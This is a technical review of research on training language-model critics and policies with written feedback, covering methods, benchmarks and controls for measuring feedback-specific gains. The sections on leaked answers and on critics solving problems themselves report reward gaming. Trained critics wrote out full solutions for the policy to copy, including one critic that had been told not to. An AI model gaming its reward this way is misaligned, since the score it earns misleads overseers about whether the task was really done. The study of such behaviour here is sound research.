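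Updating the teacher, a copy of the student that reads the feedback, too fast can also make training less effective. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares feedback from GPT-5 mini, an outside model, with feedback that the student writes using its current weights. On chemistry questions, training worked best with the teacher frozen, whichever model wrote the feedback. Updating the teacher at the fastest rate left the student less accurate than before training.

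### Checks for leaked answers

A critic that has access to the solution may reveal it, which lets the policy earn its reward by copying. Two groups have measured how often this happens.

Klissarov and colleagues checked whether each critique revealed the solution, using both string matching and a language model as a judge. The checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. The researchers ran them while evaluating existing Gemini and GPT models, before any training.

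Cupiał and colleagues gave an outside model the solution, the policy's answer and the critique, and asked it whether the critique leaked information that made the problem trivial. They tested different critics with the same policy, Gemma 4 26B, on Omni-MATH and Linguini. No more than 5% of any critic's responses contained a leak. Leaks were more common when the critic had the answer or the full solution, mostly among the smaller critics.

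Both figures are rates per critique, and a long conversation contains several critiques. If each critique had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of conversations with nine critiques would contain at least one leak. If the chance were 0.3%, under 3% of them would.

A critique can also give away most of a solution without stating the answer. In Klissarov and colleagues' differential equation example, the correct answer was $1 + 1/\sqrt{z}$. Before its successful third attempt, the trained model mentioned a hint to reconsider whether the solution approaches 1, so the critic had apparently supplied the first term of the answer. Cupiał and colleagues print a conversation about a grid puzzle in which the critic lists the correct rotation for each of the four arms of a cross, so the policy only had to draw the grid and didn't have to discover the rule. Such help is hard to distinguish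 from good teaching, so any leak rate depends on the judge's standard.

Privileged information can also show up in the trained model's own writing. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that words such as "hint" and "secret information" became more common in the messages of models trained with access to such information as training went on, and that penalizing these words reduced the problem only modestly.

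### Training a critic on the revisions it prompts

The critics described so far are mostly ordinary models following a prompt. A critic can also be trained to imitate good critiques, though its critiques can read well without helping the policy. Another option is to reward the critic when the policy's revision succeeds. In RL4F, Akyürek and colleagues first trained a small critic on human-written or synthetic critiques with supervised learning. They then used PPO to reward it based on how closely GPT-3's revisions matched reference texts.

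Xie and colleagues developed the approach for programming in a method called CTRL. Write $Q_\phi$ for a critic with weights $\phi$. Its objective is the expected reward of the revision:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0, y_1)\big], \qquad c_0 \sim Q_\phi(\cdot \mid x_0, y_0), \qquad y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0, y_0, c_0)$$

Only $\phi$ changes during training. The policy $\pi$ stays fixed, so it can be a model whose weights the developer can't access. Training proceeds as follows:

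1. The policy writes a program, and an automatic checker runs it against unit tests.
2. The test result determines a hint for the critic. If every test passed, the hint calls for brief praise. If all failed, it suggests starting again. Otherwise it contains the error message and the details of the failed test.
3. The critic writes a critique with the hint in view, and supervised training teaches it to write the same critique without the hint.
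4. Reinforcement learning then begins. The critic writes a group of critiques of the same program, and the policy writes one revision after reading each.
5. The tests score the revisions. GRPO gives each critique an advantage based on how its revision did relative to the group, and updates the critic.

The comparison in step 5 is fair because every critique in the group is about the same program, but a single revision is still a noisy test of a critique. Xie and colleagues also tried PPO, but its value function estimated a critique's worth unreliably and training was unstable.

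The critic in these experiments started as Qwen2.5-Coder, the same model as the policy, and was trained on 18,820 problems, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. The supervised stage made it better at telling right programs from wrong ones, but the policy still solved only 8.36% of CodeContests problems with its critiques, the same as with the untrained critic's. When the policy revised its programs using the supervised critic's advice, it broke almost as many correct programs as it fixed incorrect ones. After the critic's reinforcement learning, the policy solved 11.76%, compared with 10.67% when GPT-4o was the critic.

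The untrained model reached the same 11.76% when it could read test results before criticising. The trained critic did not see test results when it was used, so it had learned to find from the code alone some of what the tests would have revealed.

Over five rounds with the trained critic, the score rose to 16.24%, the 106.1% relative improvement over the first attempt claimed in the abstract. Five rounds with the untrained critic gave 9.21%, so most of the gain comes from the critic's training rather than the extra rounds. On two other sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and MBPP+, one round with the trained critic beat one round with the untrained critic by about one percentage point.

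### Advice in the middle of a task

CTRL's critic comments on finished programs. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained critics to advise an agent partway through a task. Their method, Caddie, stops the agent at a randomly chosen step and has the critic write 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent then continues from the same point once with each. If $\tau^{(i,n)}$ is the $n$th continuation after critique $i$, the critique's reward is the average final result:

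$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R\big(\tau^{(i,n)}\big)$$

Caddie computes advantages from these rewards as in GRPO. The main experiments used one continuation per critique ($N = 1$). Using five would reduce the variance due to randomness in the agent's continuations to a fifth, but in practice this gave similar final performance and took more compute. Caddie needs no example critiques or judgements about single steps, and the agent's weights stay frozen.

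Caddie's critic sees only the history that the agent sees when writing a critique. It also started as the same model, Qwen3-4B, so any advantage must come from its training. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B searched a supplied set of passages and succeeded 21.6% of the time without advice. Its success rate was 23.3% with advice from an untrained copy of itself, 29.1% with advice from the large model Kimi K3, and 46.9% with advice from the trained critic. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the trained critic's advice raised the success rate from 23.8% to 49.7%.

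In these tests the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. Timing had a large effect in a separate test that gave one critique at a fixed step. With the same critic, Qwen3-4B reached 30.9% when the critique came at step 4 and 17.8% when it came at step 3, which is worse than with no advice. Polezhaev and colleagues could explain some of these effects but not others.

Running the agent uses the most compute. Each sampled step requires 16 continuations, all starting from the same state. Returning to that state is easy when the agent searches a fixed collection of documents, but hard when it has already changed files or contacted an outside service.

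### When the critic solves the problem itself

A critic rewarded for the policy's success has an incentive to solve the problem itself. Suppose a good hint leads to a right answer 60% of the time. A complete, correct solution that the policy copies always does, so it earns the critic the maximum reward. Polezhaev and colleagues found that, after a few hundred training steps on mathematics problems, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the policy to follow.

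This critic had learned to solve the problems itself, and the policy had learned to copy its solutions. Checking for leaked privileged information would not detect this, because the critic had no answer key. The final score can still improve, but it no longer indicates that the critic gives good advice.

Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks in which the agent has to gather information that the critic doesn't have. Even in these tasks, the critic can still supply the answer. In one of their examples, a web research task, the critic was instructed not to complete the task, but it advised the agent to "return the final answer" and gave the title of the paper in question. The agent had already found the title in its search results, so the useful part of the advice was to stop searching.

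CTRL's programming problems are also self-contained, so they offer the same incentive. Revisions written after CTRL's critiques had an average similarity of 0.31 to the original program, compared with 0.48 after self-critique. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic recommends structural changes when they are needed, but a critic that dictated new solutions would produce the same pattern.

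### Training the critic and the policy together

A critic trained with a fixed policy can become outdated when the policy improves. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on MuSiQue until its score stopped improving, at 49.7% with supplied passages. The critic trained with the original model then added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved model added 13.9.

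Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, update both models in the same run. They call the method Bi-NAC and formulate it as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. Let $J(\phi,\theta)$ be the expected reward of the revision when the critic has weights $\phi$ and the policy has weights $\theta$. The critic solves

$$\max_\phi \; J\big(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\phi, \theta)$$

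This objective trains the critic on the assumption that the policy will learn to use its critiques as well as possible. Both levels maximise the same quantity, so maximising $J$ over both sets of weights at once would give the same optimal pair of models. The bilevel form can therefore only change how training reaches that optimum.

It does so through an additional term with weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\phi,\theta} \; J(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\,\big[J(\phi,\theta) - J(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))\big]$$

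The bracket is zero when the policy is already as good as it can be with this critic, and negative otherwise. The term only makes the policy's ordinary update larger, but it changes which critiques the critic's training favours. If a critique leads to success with probability $q$ for the current policy and $q^*$ for the ideal one, its weight in the critic's update is $(1+\lambda)q - \lambda q^*$. With $\lambda = 1$, a critique that works 30% of the time for the current policy has a weight of +0.2 if it would work 40% of the time for the ideal policy, and −0.2 if it would work 80% of the time.

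Singh and colleagues describe the critic as learning to help the policy after it has adapted. In the update, however, success with the adapted policy counts against a critique. Until the policy catches up, training favours advice the policy can already use.

They tested each component with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500. The first-attempt figures in the table are the final accuracy minus the reported gain between turns.

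| Training | First attempt (%) | Revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 35.4 |
| Critic only | 29.2 | 38.0 |
| Policy only, with a fixed general message as feedback | 32.2 | 39.6 |
| Both, without the bilevel term | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Both, with the bilevel term | 35.2 | 46.6 |

Joint training gave the best result, 11.2 points above no training, but 9.4 of those points came from better first attempts, written before the policy had read a critique. The gain from revision grew only from 9.6 to 11.4 points. Better first attempts are an expected benefit, because Bi-NAC also rewards first attempts that lead to successful revisions, but they are weak evidence that the critic and policy work together better. The first two rows use the same untrained policy and still differ by 3.4 points on the first attempt, so differences of a few points may be noise.

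A single 1-billion-parameter model that wrote both the critiques and the answers scored 46.8%, practically the same as the two separate models.

### Whether a trained critic helps policies it never met

Training a critic is more worthwhile if its advice also helps models it wasn't trained with. Polezhaev and colleagues tested whether this happens on MuSiQue, using critics they had trained only with Qwen3-4B, one for each search method. The table gives success rates in percent.

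| Model receiving advice | Supplied passages, no critic | Supplied passages, Caddie | Wikipedia, no critic | Wikipedia, Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 26.3 |

With supplied passages, the three new models gained 9.31 to 13.19 points. When they had to search Wikipedia, two of them gained only 0.81 points, well within the margin of error, and Kimi K3 gained 6.19. Pausing to take advice doesn't by itself explain the gains with supplied passages, because an untrained Kimi K3 critic lowered the scores of Qwen3.8-27B to 41.1% and Kimi K3 itself to 30.2%.

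Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3 had no extra training in reading Caddie's advice, so the experiment shows that a critic trained with one policy can give useful advice to others. It doesn't test whether a policy trained with one critic can use feedback from another.

CTRL's critic also transferred, though less consistently. On CodeContests, it raised GPT-4o from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five. With its own critiques, GPT-4o scored 20.97% after one round and 20.61% after five. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.36%) than with the trained one (33.39%).

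Caddie's critics also helped somewhat on new tasks. The critic trained with Wikipedia raised the average success of each of two models on all three kinds of new task, which were web research, shop and airline tasks. For example, Qwen3.8-27B went from 50.3% to 58.1% on the shop tasks. But the critic trained on supplied passages lowered the same model's score on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%. These test sets have only 20 to 64 tasks each.

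The most helpful advice differed between models. On web research, Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early and benefited most from suggestions about what to search for next. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence, so telling it to answer helped most. Training the critic at random steps may have prepared it for these differences. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained the critic only at steps where Qwen3-4B requested help, the critic did about as well with Qwen3-4B but transferred less consistently to other models.

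Unfamiliarity with the policy doesn't seem to be the main limit on transfer. When passages were supplied, the original critic raised the scores of three unfamiliar models by more than nine points each, but it added only two points for the version of Qwen3-4B that had already trained on MuSiQue. Much of its advice may therefore be about how to approach such questions, which helps any model that hasn't yet learned how.

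## Whether training improves revision at inference time

Tests of revision typically count how many problems the policy has solved by each turn of its exchange with a critic. This count usually rises even if the policy ignores the critiques. Whether the rise is evidence that the policy learned from the critiques depends on when the conversation stops and what the researchers compare the result with.

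### Accuracy, gain and the stopping rule

Researchers write acc@$k$ for the share of problems solved at or before turn $k$. Raw gain is the increase since the first attempt, and normalised gain is that increase as a share of the problems that the first attempt left unsolved:

$$\text{gain@}K = \text{acc@}K - \text{acc@}1, \qquad \text{ngain@}K = \frac{\text{acc@}K - \text{acc@}1}{1 - \text{acc@}1}$$

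A policy that starts well has less room to improve, so raw gain puts it at a disadvantage. In the experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68.3% of Codeforces programming problems on its first attempt and about 81% within ten attempts, averaged over many critics. Gemma4-31B went from 57.5% to 91.1%. The raw gains are about 13 and 34 points, and the normalised gains are 41% and 79%. Gemma4-31B leads on both measures, though normalised gain still slightly disadvantages GPT-OSS-120B, because its remaining problems were presumably harder.

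Both measures include gains the models would have made without critiques. When they tried again without a critic, GPT-OSS-120B gained 9.4 points and Gemma4-31B gained 27.1, which was most of Gemma4-31B's improvement with feedback. Subtracting these gains leaves a *feedback-specific gain* of only about 3.5 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 6.5 for Gemma4-31B.

The stopping rule also affects the score. In most of these tests, a checker ends the conversation at the first correct answer, so a problem counts as solved if any of the first $k$ answers was right, and the score can't fall as $k$ grows. Suppose a policy ignores every critique and has an independent 40% chance of being right on each attempt. It would solve 92% of problems within five turns under this rule, but if it always revised through the fifth turn, its final answer would be right only 40% of the time. A user without a checker wouldn't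 know which of the five answers to keep.

Stopping early also means the policy never has to respond to criticism of a correct answer. This hides the kind of damage that Xie and colleagues found in programming, where a policy revising all its programs broke almost as many correct programs as it fixed incorrect ones. Stopping early is reasonable if the same checker will be available in use, as with a program that comes with a full set of tests. Otherwise, it makes the system look better than it would be in use.

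### What retrying alone achieves

Cupiał and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of using the critique from the effect of extra attempts. They tested thirteen open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model served as both policy and critic, and every policy was paired with every critic, for 169 pairs. Each pair worked on 512 Omni-MATH problems, 512 Codeforces problems, 300 Linguini puzzles and 400 ARC-AGI puzzles, with up to ten attempts per problem. The critics did not have the reference solutions.

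In the control, the policy received no critique, only a request to correct its solution. Because the conversation stopped at the first correct answer, this request implied that the last answer was wrong. The table shows the average gain in percentage points by the tenth attempt.

| Task | Retrying alone | Self-critique | Average critic | Best critic for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
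| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, policies reached a final accuracy of 43.9% by retrying alone and 60.5% with critiques from their best critics. Retrying alone achieved 56% of the gain made with the best critics, and the critiques added the remaining 16.6 points. With an average critic, critiques added only 7.6 points, and retrying alone achieved 73% of the total gain.

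The figures for the best critics are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each policy's best critic using the same problems on which they report its score. If all thirteen critics were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 3 points on average. Real differences between the critics make the bias smaller.

The control also uses less computation. A critic could write up to 8,192 tokens per turn, as many as the policy, and a policy that used those tokens for further attempts would have solved more problems. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI, the critics also saw reports on how the answer had failed, such as the details of the first failed test. The retrying policy apparently did not see these reports. Some of the gain on those tasks may come from this information rather than from the critic's reasoning about it.

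Some of the retry gain may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 12% of Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, fewer than the far smaller Gemma4-E2B, but reached 61.7% by retrying alone. Its first answers may often have exceeded the length limit or used the wrong format. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump at the second attempt can indicate such problems. Subtracting the retry gain removes much of this effect, which is another reason to include the control.

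### Self-critique and the early turns

The effect of self-critique varied widely between models. On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen models had higher final accuracy with their own critiques than with retrying, six had lower accuracy, and one had the same. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%. On Linguini, self-critique added only 0.6 points to average final accuracy.

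Self-critique's largest apparent advantage over retries is on ARC-AGI, where final accuracy was 8.7 points higher, but a mismatch between two Gemma4-31B runs inflates this figure. The model solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the retry run and 53.3% in the self-critique run, although it had not yet read a critique in either. Without that model, the advantage falls to about 5 points.

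Most of the improvement came early. Depending on the task, policies made 30.5% to 58.1% of their total gain on the second attempt and 70.8% to 86.8% by the fifth. Cupiał and colleagues recommend collecting training data from short conversations with informative feedback. But the early improvement is not evidence that the policies used the feedback, because a policy with a fixed 30% chance of success on every attempt would make 31% of its gain on the second attempt and 79% by the fifth.

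The policies in the main experiment saw only their latest exchange with the critic. In a smaller experiment with the Gemma 4 models, showing the last five exchanges instead of one raised average accuracy over the ten turns by 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 on Codeforces. A list of earlier failures might also help a retrying policy avoid repeating wrong answers, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

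None of these models was trained specifically to use critiques, so the study provides a baseline for trained policies but can't show what training adds.

### Open-ended answers and blind judges

Most chatbot requests, unlike mathematics and programming problems, have no automatic checker, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. This can hide the benefit of a critique.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations, as well as on the planted errors described earlier. They kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which excludes, for example, a request to make a recipe vegan. A judge that could read the feedback decided whether each revision had addressed it. Gemini 3 Flash addressed the feedback in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 89% after reading it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26%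 and 53%.

The model revised its answer in both conditions, so the comparison controls for the extra attempt. But it favours the revisions written with feedback, because it measures whether they did what the user asked. The judge's decisions also agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on planted errors.

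The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. They looked at the cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should have chosen it. On planted errors, the judge did so 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. On real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%, though these are less certain because the researchers used the weaker judgements to select the cases. The judge could also declare a tie, so choosing at random would have given less than 50%.

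A judge may miss a correction for the same reason the policy needed a critique to make it. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have repaired the error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback itself. Judging revisions this way therefore tends to understate the feedback-specific gain on the errors where critiques matter most.

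### How close good critiques bring a model to its ceiling

Jiang and colleagues tested how much a model can improve when its critic is nearly ideal. They used three Llama models, and Claude 3.7 both with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the right answer and, where one existed, a full solution. Each model had up to ten attempts and could see all its earlier answers and their critiques. None of the models had special training for this exchange.

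The researchers compared each model's accuracy with what it would reach if it acted on all the feedback it received. Every model levelled off below this target, usually after improving quickly for two to four rounds. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below it on the AIME mathematics contest and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers call this shortfall *feedback friction*.

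Good critiques helped despite the friction. For the Llama models, the researchers included a control with feedback that said only that the answer was wrong. With full critiques, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than in the control, a difference of eight problems out of 30. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more than in the control. This comparison separates the effect of the critiques' content from the effect of extra attempts for the Llama models, but the researchers left Claude out of it because of the cost.

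The GPQA result with bare verdicts shows a more basic failure to eliminate rejected answers. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would answer every question correctly by its fourth attempt. Llama-4-Maverick reached only about 86% accuracy in ten attempts. On other multiple-choice tasks, models also kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

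Making the models vary their answers helped somewhat. Raising the sampling temperature at each round, which makes output more random, had little effect by itself. Results improved when the researchers also sampled 25 answers per round and discarded any that had already failed. The models still did not reach their targets, so repeating answers explains only part of the shortfall.

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that the Claude models never solved, to find out whether bad critiques were to blame. Depending on the task and model, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to a failure to incorporate the feedback, and most of the others to poor critiques. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The researchers call the failure to incorporate feedback "feedback resistance", but the category also includes cases where the model may have tried to follow the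 advice and been unable to. In hexadecimal multiplication, for example, no model exceeded 20% accuracy, and inability seems at least as likely an explanation as resistance.

Researchers have tested several possible reasons why models resist correction. Models were no more resistant on familiar subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and hardly more resistant on problems that needed more steps of reasoning. Different models also resisted correction on different questions, which suggests that the questions alone are not the cause.

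The first version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence as the reason models resist correction, based partly on the five-digit multiplication test described earlier. That test measured confidence by the average probability of the words in the model's first answer. The later conference version used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. By this measure, confident models resisted correction more. Overconfidence is therefore a more promising explanation than the first test suggested.

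A model with low semantic entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so it would also gain little from retrying without a critique. To show that confidence makes a model use feedback less, one would have to subtract the gain from retrying alone, separately for confident and unconfident answers.

### MulFeRL

The best evidence on trained policies comes from Li and colleagues, whose method, MulFeRL, uses critiques only on problems where ordinary GRPO has nothing to learn from. Training works as follows:

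1. The policy answers a problem eight times. If some answers are right and others wrong, GRPO updates the policy as usual. If all are right, the method skips the problem.
2. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o criticises them in pairs and merges its comments into one critique, which names the main mistake and lists steps to fix it.
3. The policy solves the problem again eight times, with the critique in a fixed slot at the start of its reasoning. The prompt omits the earlier answers, apart from a line or two that the critique may quote.
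4. If the new group is mixed, GRPO updates the policy with the critique still in the prompt. If all eight are wrong again, the critic gets one more try.

A very good critique can make all eight new answers correct, which again leaves GRPO without an update. MulFeRL then compares the successful answers with the failed ones from the turn before. For a successful answer $y^+$ and a failed answer $y^-$, the loss is

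$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+) - s(y^-) - \gamma\,]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\gamma$ is a margin, and $s(y)$ is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for answer $y$ and a fixed reference model's, averaged over the answer's tokens. Lowering the loss makes the successful answer more likely relative to the failed one.

Removing this term lowered average first-attempt accuracy by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is surprising because the published settings, $\tau = 0.005$ and a weight of 0.01, limit the term's effect on any answer to 0.00005 on a scale where a typical GRPO advantage is about 1. One of the settings may be a misprint.

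Without a critic, the trained Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% on eight sets of mathematics and science questions, compared with 61.2% after GRPO and 63.7% after Critique-GRPO. Training it to imitate GPT-4o's own solutions, with about the same amount of GPT-4o use, gave 66.2%, so access to a stronger model probably explains much of the gain. The researchers also tried Song and colleagues' feedback modeling, which scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO with Qwen3-4B and 0.5 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B.

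They also varied the number of critique turns allowed in training from zero to five. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few turns and then levelled off, while the time per training step kept growing. The standard test used a single answer without a critic, so this is mainly evidence about first attempts.

### Whether MulFeRL's policy uses critiques better

Li and colleagues tested revision by giving the three trained versions of Qwen3-4B several rounds of critiques from GPT-4o on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems. All three improved with each round before levelling off, and the one trained with MulFeRL scored highest throughout. The researchers take this as a sign that MulFeRL uses feedback effectively.

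But MulFeRL was already ahead before the first critique. It scored 55.8% on its first attempt, compared with 51.1% for Critique-GRPO and 49.9% for GRPO. In a separate test on the same questions with one round of critiques, MulFeRL scored 61.8%, a gain of 6.1 points and the smallest of the three. Critique-GRPO gained 7.5 points to reach 58.5%, and GRPO gained 6.6 to reach 56.4%.

That test covered all eight question sets. To control for the extra attempt, it included a version in which the feedback indicated only whether the answer was right. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the difference between the two kinds of feedback in percentage points.

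| Model and training | First attempt | After a bare verdict | After a full critique | Feedback-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Critique-GRPO | 63.7 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, MulFeRL | 68.4 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 39.6 | 41.4 | 43.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MulFeRL | 46.3 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 4.4 |

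Critique training appears to make models slightly better at using critiques. MulFeRL's feedback-specific gain exceeds GRPO's by 0.9 points with one model and 2.0 with the other. The averages have standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points across runs, so the smaller difference could be partly noise. This comparison slightly disadvantages MulFeRL, which had fewer wrong answers left to repair. Its gains are 9.6% and 8.4% of the problems still unsolved after a bare verdict, roughly double GRPO's 5.6% and 4.1%.

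Even so, MulFeRL leads after a critique mostly because its first attempts are better. Critiques still helped the GRPO policies, which had never read one in training, and the GRPO-trained policy in Zhang and colleagues' preliminary test.

Each method used the prompt format from its own training, so format differences may explain some of the gaps. The test also covers only one round, with the same critic MulFeRL had in training. However, misleading feedback could push scores below those of the first attempt, so the test evidently didn't protect correct answers as the usual stopping rule does.

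### Changing the feedback in training and in testing

In the comparison of full critiques with bare verdicts described earlier, Song and colleagues gave the policy two attempts with both kinds of feedback, so extra attempts can't explain any difference in results. But the type of feedback differed in testing as well as in training, so the experiment can't separate a skill learned in training from the help a critique gives during the test.

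Li and colleagues come closer to separating these effects. When they trained Qwen3-4B with MulFeRL on bare verdicts and tested it with one round of bare verdicts, it scored 64.4%. After training on full critiques, it scored 69.1% when tested with bare verdicts and 72.1% when tested with full critiques. Changing the feedback in training accounted for 4.7 points of the 7.7-point difference, and changing it in the test accounted for 3.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the training change added 4.3 points and the test change added 4.4.

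Most of the 4.7-point gain does not come from skill at reading critiques, since the policy had none to read when it scored 69.1%. A fourth combination, a policy trained on bare verdicts and tested with full critiques, would measure that skill. If this policy gained as much from full critiques as the one trained on them, then training on critiques would have improved the model's answers but not its use of advice. Neither group reports this test. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues found larger gains over many turns with their conversational training, but they also lack such a control.

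## Whether the skill carries over to critics not seen in training

Li and colleagues tested MulFeRL's policy with critiques from GPT-4o, which had also criticised it in training. In use, a model may get comments from a user, a compiler or a newer model than any it trained with. Training could teach a policy to use criticism in general, or only to respond to one critic's habits. For example, if the training critic always named the faulty step in its first sentence, a policy could earn its reward by acting on that sentence and ignoring the rest. It would then do badly with a person who opens with praise.

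### Ways a critic can be new

A critic can differ from the training critic in at least six respects, and each could upset a different habit.

| What changes | Example | What the policy may have come to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT replaces Gemma | One model's phrasing and order of points |
| Strength | A small model replaces a large one | Diagnoses that are nearly always right |
| Knowledge | A critic with test results replaces one with the solution | Hints that point towards the answer |
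| Style | Short, casual remarks replace full explanations | Complete and well-organised comments |
| Subject | Comments on programs replace comments on proofs | Repairs that only work in mathematics |
| Human or machine | A user replaces a language model | Patience, consistency and clear wording |

These changes tend to occur together. A human critic usually differs from a model in style and knowledge too, and a critic of programs typically has test results, while a critic of mathematics has a solution. An experiment that changes several things at once can show that a skill is robust, but if the policy does badly, it doesn't show which change was responsible.

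Testing transfer requires training a policy on one style of feedback and testing it on another. Luo and colleagues compared casual comments with a reviewer's comments, but they trained and tested each policy with the same style, so the 2.5-point difference measures how useful each style is for training.

### A measure of transfer

Let $G(\pi, C)$ be the feedback-specific gain of policy $\pi$ with critic $C$. A simple measure of transfer is then

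$$T = \frac{G(\pi, C_{\text{new}})}{G(\pi, C_{\text{train}})}$$

A value of 1 means that the policy gains as much from the new critic as from the training critic. A value of 0 means that the new critic's comments help no more than another try would, and a negative value means that they make the results worse.

Suppose a trained policy solves 50% of problems within five attempts by retrying alone, 62% with its training critic and 58% with a new critic. The gains are 12 and 8 points, so $T$ is 0.67. The smaller gain could mean that the policy has trouble reading the new critic's advice or that the advice is less useful. Testing both critics with the policy as it was before training would help tell these explanations apart. The next table gives two possible results, with invented numbers.

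| Policy | Gain with training critic | Gain with new critic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 12 | 8 |
| Untrained, if the new critic is less useful | 6 | 3 |
| Untrained, if the new critic is more useful | 6 | 8 |

If the untrained policy gains 6 and 3 points, training added 6 points with the familiar critic and 5 with the new one, so 83% of the benefit carried over. If it gains 6 and 8, training added nothing with the new critic. $T$ is 0.67 either way, so the more informative ratio is the one between what training added in each case:

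$$T_{\text{training}} = \frac{G(\pi_{\text{trained}}, C_{\text{new}}) - G(\pi_{\text{untrained}}, C_{\text{new}})}{G(\pi_{\text{trained}}, C_{\text{train}}) - G(\pi_{\text{untrained}}, C_{\text{train}})}$$

Both ratios are hard to estimate when gains are small. MulFeRL's feedback-specific gain with Qwen3-4B was 3 points. If each accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point, estimates of $T$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 when its true value is 1. The second ratio would be far noisier, because with that model MulFeRL's gain exceeded GRPO's by only 0.9 points.

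No study of critique training appears to report either ratio. The published experiments vary the critic but leave out the retry control, the untrained policy or both.

### Different critics in training, the same critic in the test

Cook and colleagues ran the most direct test of a new critic. They trained copies of Gemma 3 12B with critics of different strengths, then tested every copy on Omni-MATH with the same critic, an ordinary Gemma 3 12B. The strength of the training critic made little difference. In a separate test, they paired the untrained policy with critics of different strengths, and the stronger critics helped noticeably more.

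The policies trained with stronger critics than Gemma had not seen Gemma in training, but they did about as well with it as the policy that had. If each policy had mainly learned the quirks of its own critic, the one trained with Gemma should have done better.

The result has two other possible explanations. A policy might learn more from a stronger critic but lose that advantage when it switches to Gemma. Testing each policy with its own training critic as well would reveal such a loss. The training might also have mainly taught the policies to vary their answers after a failure, which hardly depends on which critic writes the critiques.

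All the critics also gave hints based on a reference solution, so the experiment supports transfer between models that criticise in much the same way. The test with stronger critics used only the untrained policy, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained with a weak critic can take full advantage of a stronger one.

### From mathematics to code and back

Cook and colleagues also changed the subject and the critic's information at the same time. They trained Gemma on mathematics and tested it on LiveCodeBench, where the critic was given the results of public test cases instead of a reference solution. In the other direction, they trained Gemma on 2,000 programming problems with a critic that was given test results, then tested it on Omni-MATH.

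They report that the ability to use feedback carried over in both directions between mathematics and code. When the policy was trained on mathematics conversations and tested on code, its first attempts were about as good as before, but it had a clear lead over later turns, so it had evidently not just become a better programmer. But a habit of trying something different after a failure would also carry over to code, probably more easily than skill at interpreting comments, and the test had no retry control.

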